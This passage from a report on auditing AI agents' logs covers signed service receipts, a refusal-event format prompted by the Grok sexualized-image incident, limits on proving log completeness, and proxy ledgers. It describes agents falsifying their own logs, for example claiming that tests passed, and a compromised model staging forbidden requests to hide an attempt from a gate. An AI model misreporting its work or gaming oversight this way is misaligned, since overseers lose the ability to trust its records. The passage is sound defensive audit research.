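3. The service writes a receipt with the time, hashes of the request and the response, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
4. The service encrypts the receipt to the owner, signs the result with its own key and publishes it in a transparency log.
5. The owner looks up receipts by the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

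Encryption makes a public log possible, although outsiders can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. Only the owner can decrypt the receipts, so a regulator would have to rely on the owner, which may be the company under examination. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt to a regulator but has not built this.

Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the operator's software and the network between them and the service. The attacker can submit anything to the log but does not have the service's signing key, so an invented receipt fails the signature check. The key isolation term in the bound on forgery now depends on the bank's security instead of the company's.

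A dishonest company could still obtain false receipts from a service that colluded with it. It might also set up its own service and get that service's key into the registry that owners use to look up signers. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from all the services involved in an action, but this does not help if there was only one. Someone who copied the agent's token could also make calls that produced genuine receipts in the agent's name. Ganesan's hardware-bound tokens would make such a copy useless.

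In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes. The test program ran a mock log internally, so the times exclude network delays. The Sello package for Python (version 0.1.13, June 2026) lets a service issue receipts with a few lines of code. Figuera says that no service has adopted the protocol and that services have little reason to do so unless the law requires receipts, payment depends on them or customers will pay more for them.

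### Three dates for a stolen key

Suppose the gate lets the 48,000-dollar request through by mistake, and the bank refuses it under its own limit. The bank publishes its receipt on 12 November. A thief copies the bank's signing key on 16 November, and the bank revokes the key on 20 November.

Figuera's rule rejects receipts that the log added at or after revocation, whatever date they contain. Owners would lose the genuine refusal if they rejected everything signed with the stolen key, and the thief could write "12 November" on a forgery if they relied on the date inside each receipt.

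| Receipt | Date inside it | Date the log added it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine refusal | 12 November | 12 November | Accepted |
| Forgery published after the revocation | 12 November | 23 November | Rejected |
| Forgery published before the revocation | 12 November | 18 November | Accepted |

The rule wrongly accepts the forgery of 18 November because the thief published it before the bank revoked the key. If the bank can find out when the theft happened, it could backdate the revocation to 16 November, but owners would then also reject four days of genuine receipts. The Notary Project, which develops a tool for signing software, does not use timestamps to accept signatures made before a revocation, because the key may have been stolen earlier.

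The rule has precedents, although Figuera suggests that it is new. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) describes using a third party's timestamp to show that a signature was made before its certificate was revoked. Chrome applied a similar rule to two certificate authorities in 2025. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, the browser would still accept website certificates from these authorities if their earliest log timestamp was 31 July or earlier.

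The rule also needs a log whose dates nobody can change. Sello's reference log is Rekor, which the Sigstore project runs for software signatures. Rekor's original version takes the time from its own clock and leaves it out of the Merkle tree, so the recorded time could change without detection, as Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains. The newer version provides no signed timestamps, so users get them from a separate authority.

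Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* lists other changes that affect Sello. Rekor v2 has no search index, which owners would need to find their receipts, and it has dropped the entry type for COSE, the signature format Sello uses. Sigstore still runs the original version but plans to close it to new entries eventually, with a year's notice. To move to v2, Sello would need outside timestamps, its own index and a different way to package its receipts.

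### Requests that never reach the bank

In the original payment example, the gate blocks the transfer inside the company. The bank receives no call, so it cannot issue a receipt. Sello's "denied" status applies only when a service refuses a call under its own rules.

Figuera does not discuss requests that a gate stops before they leave the operator. The design also bars any gateway the operator controls from signing receipts, so the program that could have recorded the block cannot sign one.

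This omission affects how an owner should interpret the log. Figuera notes that if an agent calls no services, the owner cannot tell whether it did nothing or acted through other channels, and treats missing receipts as a weak sign of misbehaviour. But a gate that blocks every request also leaves the log empty. Figuera also suggests comparing the agent's own trace with the receipts, and takes a call without a receipt to mean that the agent lied or the service colluded. The blocked transfer would be flagged this way even if the agent had reported its attempt accurately and the bank was honest.

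Figuera sketches a version in which chosen services send heartbeats every few seconds, whether or not the agent has called. These would show that the bank's messages were getting through, but they would not solve the problem, because the bank would still have no record of the blocked request.

The bank's receipts can, however, expose some false records of refusal. If the gate's record shows a block and the bank's receipt shows "success" for the same request, one of them is wrong. Zhao describes a similar comparison in an invented case, where a mail gateway logged the delivery of an email but the authorisation server had no approval for it.

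The two designs could also work together, although neither paper proposes it. When the authenticator signs for the 6,500-dollar payment, its assertion carries h₅₂ to the bank. Sello's receipts have an optional field for a service's own data, so the bank could put h₅₂ there, sign the receipt and publish it. If the company then deleted or changed the record of the refused transfer, its records would no longer match a receipt that it could not forge. As with any outside timestamp, the company could still have invented the refusal before the bank signed the receipt.

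## Refusals that were never recorded

The checks so far apply only to existing records, but a company can leave a refusal, or the request behind it, out of its records from the start. Signatures and hash chains protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the existing records. They don't ensure that the log covers every relevant event, which is called completeness. A log can pass every integrity check with half of the events missing.

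*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format meant to expose some of these gaps. The format covers requests for text, images and other content rather than tool calls, but its logs have the same completeness problem as a gate's log. The draft comes from the VeritasChain Standards Organization and, like the four formats compared earlier, is one author's proposal. Kamimura knows of no implementation outside that organisation, which has a proof of concept but has not yet assessed it against the format.

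### The Grok images

Kamimura is responding to an incident involving Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account on X to alter photos of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Their analysis for the New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images over a slightly longer period, including more than 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101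 such images in a random sample of 20,000.

X limited image creation through the account to paying users on 8 January, and a week later it barred images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January (*Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*). The European Commission announced another on 26 January and said the risks "seem to have materialised" (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The outcome of the Commission's investigation was still undecided in December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

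Kamimura writes that Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that moderation was working. The first part is a fair summary if "harmful" means "sexualized", though the Center's count included adults in swimwear. The second goes beyond these sources. Conger and colleagues quote X as having "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, but X said this while announcing new restrictions and did not claim that its filters had worked in the preceding weeks. The closest match is an earlier risk report in which X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk under managed controls. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports.

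Kamimura also writes that outsiders could not verify whether refusals had occurred. That is plausible, since Conger and colleagues could count the images Grok posted but not the requests it turned down. But outsiders did not need a record of refusals to see that the safeguards had failed, because the images were public. Such records would matter more for Grok's separate app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private after the new restrictions.

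### One outcome for every attempt

Kamimura's format has four types of event:

- **ATTEMPT:** the system received a request. The event contains a hash of the prompt, and the system must create it before any safety check begins.
- **DENY:** the system refused the request. A risk category and a reason are optional.
- **GENERATE:** the system produced the content. A hash of the output is optional.
- **ERROR:** the system failed for a technical reason, without making a policy decision.

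The last three events are outcomes, and each records which attempt it belongs to. The system signs every event and should register it in a transparency log. A DENY event can record either a filter's block or the model's own refusal, because Kamimura treats the whole AI system as the signer. The signing program must still be separate from the model. Kamimura suggests keeping the signing key in an HSM only for the most demanding uses.

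The format's main rule, the completeness invariant, requires exactly one outcome for each registered attempt. The totals must therefore satisfy

|ATTEMPT| = |DENY| + |GENERATE| + |ERROR|

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests, generates 912 images, denies 80 requests and fails on 8. The table shows what happens to the sum if the company tampers with the log.

| What the company does | Attempts | Generated | Denied | Errors | Sum of outcomes |
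|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records everything correctly | 1,000 | 912 | 80 | 8 | 1,000, matches |
| Deletes one denial | 1,000 | 912 | 79 | 8 | 999, does not match |
| Omits one denial and its attempt | 999 | 912 | 79 | 8 | 999, matches |
| Records one generated image as a denial | 1,000 | 911 | 81 | 8 | 1,000, matches |
| Omits 500 generated images and their attempts | 500 | 412 | 80 | 8 | 500, matches |

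The sum fails only in the row with the deleted denial. In the last row, the company has hidden half of its traffic, which doubles its apparent denial rate from 8% to 16%, but the sum still holds because every remaining attempt has a recorded outcome.

A checker has to pair each recorded attempt with its own outcome, because the totals can match even if one attempt has two outcomes and another has none. An unpaired attempt can also have an innocent cause, such as a crash or a request still waiting for human review. Kamimura asks companies to document how long outcomes may take but sets no deadline, so a company could indefinitely describe a missing denial as late.

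The mislabelling in the fourth row might be detected if someone finds the image online. An outsider could hash the file and look for a GENERATE event with the same hash. But the output hash is optional, and a website that compresses the image would change its hash, so a failed search would prove little.

In the August draft, Kamimura wrote that creating the ATTEMPT event before the safety check "prevents" a company from logging only safe requests. The October draft corrects this overstatement and claims only that an attempt without an outcome becomes visible if the company has registered the attempt. Kamimura also added that removing an attempt together with its outcome preserves the invariant that every attempt has an outcome. A transparency log can expose such a removal if the events were already registered, but not if the company never registered either one.

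### What a signed log can support

Financial auditors distinguish between whether the recorded transactions occurred and whether the accounts include every transaction. Zhao applies this distinction to AI agents and allows three verdicts on a claim: the records support it, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

Suppose users sent the image system 1,000 requests and it refused every forbidden one. If they had sent one more, and that request had produced a forbidden image that the company never logged, the company's log would still contain the same 2,000 events, with the same signatures and hashes. By Zhao's lemma about identical records, an auditor who has only this log must answer "undecidable" when asked whether the system refused every forbidden request.

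Zhao generalises the example in two corollaries. No sound rule can support the claim if a violation could always have happened without changing any record that the company does not write. Adding signatures, a hash chain or outside checkpoints to the company's entries does not help, because an event the company never submitted changes none of them. The same reasoning applies to the claim "every action was logged". To support it, an auditor needs a record that the company does not write and that every relevant action must reach.

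A claim of complete logging is easier to contradict than to support, because one confirmed exception is enough. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway lists four. The mismatch shows a problem with the claim of complete logging or with the use of the account. It does not show who sent the fourth email, because a person might have used the agent's account.

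Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never records one that did not happen. That is reasonable for sent emails, since few companies would invent evidence of their own violations, but not for refusals, which a company may gain from inventing. An auditor of blocked actions therefore has to check that the recorded blocks occurred and that none are missing.

### A second log outside the agent's software

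Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues made aider falsify its own log to show the difference an outside record makes. Of the 28 false logs, half were missing a reply and half had an added claim that all the tests had passed. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a second log, the ledger, flagged all of them.

The ledger works because aider cannot do its job without communicating with the model and acting on the computer. A separate proxy saves every request and reply between aider and the model, and another process records each program that starts and each file that changes. Dai and colleagues then compare the ledger with aider's own log. Aider has omitted any model reply that appears only in the ledger, and invented any statement in its log that never passed through the proxy.

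This was an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting logs from 84 new runs with three coding tools. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and did not wrongly report invented text in any of the 84 unaltered logs. Careful reading was much less reliable. When Dai and colleagues asked a model whether aider's logs were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 that omitted a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones.

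The ledger also exposed real refusals that nobody had recorded. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of the unmodified software with no attacker involved, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved logs, though the logs looked orderly. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of them because they came in a group and 14 because of an argument it did not accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two.

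A similar ledger could supply the second record that is missing when a payment is blocked. The bank never receives the 48,000-dollar request, so the ledger has to record it as it leaves the model, before it reaches the gate. An auditor could then compare the ledger with the gate's records to find calls that were never recorded as approved or blocked, and fabricated blocks that match no call.

Whoever runs the ledger could alter it, but Dai and colleagues assume the operator is honest. If the company uses a model through an outside provider, the ledger can also be checked against the provider's stored copies of the calls. This check isn't available to a company that runs its own model. For the 84 runs, the provider returned all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For two coding tools tested later, it returned only 426 of 584 calls.

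The tool can also give the model false text, which then enters the ledger through the proxy. In another 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failed test results to passes before either the model or the log received them. The proxy recorded the false passes, but the other half of the ledger exposed them in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, because the test program's exit code still indicated failure.

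### Staged blocks

A company can make its gate look effective without forging or omitting records, by sending forbidden requests itself and letting the gate block them. Each record is then true, in that the gate did receive and refuse the request at the stated time.

Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 image requests were forbidden. The filter denied 80 and let 20 through, so it caught 80%. The company then sends 900 forbidden prompts that it knows the filter will catch.

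| | Before | After staging 900 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Denials | 80 | 980 |
| Denials as a share of attempts | 8% | 52% |
| Share of forbidden requests caught | 80% | 98% |
| Forbidden images produced | 20 | 20 |

The completeness invariant still holds, since 912 + 980 + 8 = 1,900, and every signature is valid, but the filter is no better than before. The share of blocked actions, which the KNOX paper proposes as a sign of readiness for the market, is therefore weak evidence of safety. A low count is just as unclear, because a month without blocks could mean that the agent requested nothing forbidden, that the gate missed everything, or that the company left the blocks out of the record.

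A compromised model can stage blocks too, without the company's knowledge. It could send thousands of obviously forbidden requests to hide one revealing attempt among them, or to make a gate look reliable before trying a request the gate would miss.

Grouping denials by sender could expose a script that sent 900 of the refused requests. Kamimura's format has a field for the sender's pseudonym, but the field is optional and the company fills it in, so the company could attribute the script's requests to many invented accounts. Honest companies also send forbidden requests to test their filters. They should label these tests and report them separately from customers' requests.

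*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) separates a record's conformance to a format, which software can check, from its fidelity to what happened, which needs evidence from outside the record. A fabricated denial fails only on fidelity. A staged denial passes both tests but misleads readers, who assume that a customer or an agent made the request in ordinary work. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisations considered it positive, but some described colleagues who classified events favourably or falsified records. The survey does not measure how common these practices are, but it gives auditors a reason to look for them.

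### Ways to expose missing requests

If a company registers each attempt with an outside log before running its filter, it has to decide whether to hide a request without knowing whether the filter will block it. Kamimura requires the system to record each attempt before the safety check, but suggests registering those records only daily for basic uses, which would give the company up to a day to discard an attempt and its outcome together. For the most demanding uses, Kamimura suggests registering within seconds. A stricter system could hold each request until the log returned a receipt, which would add some delay. Even then, the company could read a prompt and keep it out of the logged system.

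**Sequence numbers.** Unlike the payment records, Kamimura's events are not numbered consecutively. Each has a unique identifier, preferably one that combines the time with random digits, so a missing event leaves no gap. Consecutive numbers would be better if a signer that the company cannot reset assigned them before anyone knew the outcome. But a request that never reaches the signer gets no number, so its absence would still leave no gap. Similarly, signed heartbeats can show that a signer is running but not that every request reaches it.

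If an outside party holds a copy of the log's latest root, the company cannot later delete the records of an attempt and its denial unnoticed. But the root covers only events that the company submitted.

An independent gateway can count requests before they reach the company's system. If it counts 1,003 and the log has 1,000 attempts, three are missing or need another explanation, such as an automatic retry. The count is complete only if every request has to go through the gateway. Dai and colleagues enforced this in the 84 runs by giving each coding tool a network connection that led only to the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. An audit can easily cover too few routes. In the Grok incident, a perfect log of Grok's account on X would have contained none of the images that users made in the app or on the website.

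Even with an enclave, all requests still need to pass through a single route. Attestation can show that a program records every request it receives, but the company could send some requests to a second copy of the model that keeps no log. Kamimura therefore warns that attestation alone does not show that a company logged every request.

**Test requests from the auditor.** An auditor can send requests from ordinary accounts and then look for them in the log. In Kamimura's format, the log stores only a hash of each prompt, but the auditor knows the prompt and can compute the hash, provided the company discloses how it encodes prompts. If the company omits a fraction *f* of requests at random, the chance that at least one of *n* test requests is missing is

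1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a company omits 1% of requests at random, an auditor who sends 300 test requests has a 95% chance of finding a gap in the log. If it omits 0.1%, the auditor needs to send about 3,000. But companies have little reason to omit requests at random. If this company hides only the 20 forbidden images, harmless test requests will all appear in the log, so the auditor also has to send forbidden requests that might get past the filter. The company must not be able to recognise the auditor's accounts, or it could take special care to log their requests.

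Test requests also measure the filter better than the company's own count, because the auditor chooses the requests and knows how many are forbidden. If the filter blocks 160 of 200 forbidden requests, the auditor can estimate a catch rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, whatever the company has staged. The estimate applies to requests like the ones the auditor sent, and an attacker may find others that get past the filter more often.

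### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

European law will require logs for some AI systems. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-keeping* gives the three purposes that these logs must serve:

- to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
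- to help the provider monitor the system after it reaches the market
- to help the organisation using the system monitor its operation

A blocked attempt to send 48,000 dollars to an unknown account could be relevant to all three, but the wording does not mention refusals. Only remote biometric identification systems have minimum log contents, listed in *Article 12*: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

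The article does not require signatures, hash chains or a record made by anyone outside the company. Zhao points out that it also does not specify which records would settle a claim about an agent, or who should write them. Kamimura offers the refusal format for companies with such logging duties but says that using it does not by itself establish compliance.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. These systems, listed in Annex III of the Act, include those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus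 on AI has been published*.

A general image generator or an agent that pays a company's invoices probably falls into neither group. The Commission is investigating Grok under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.
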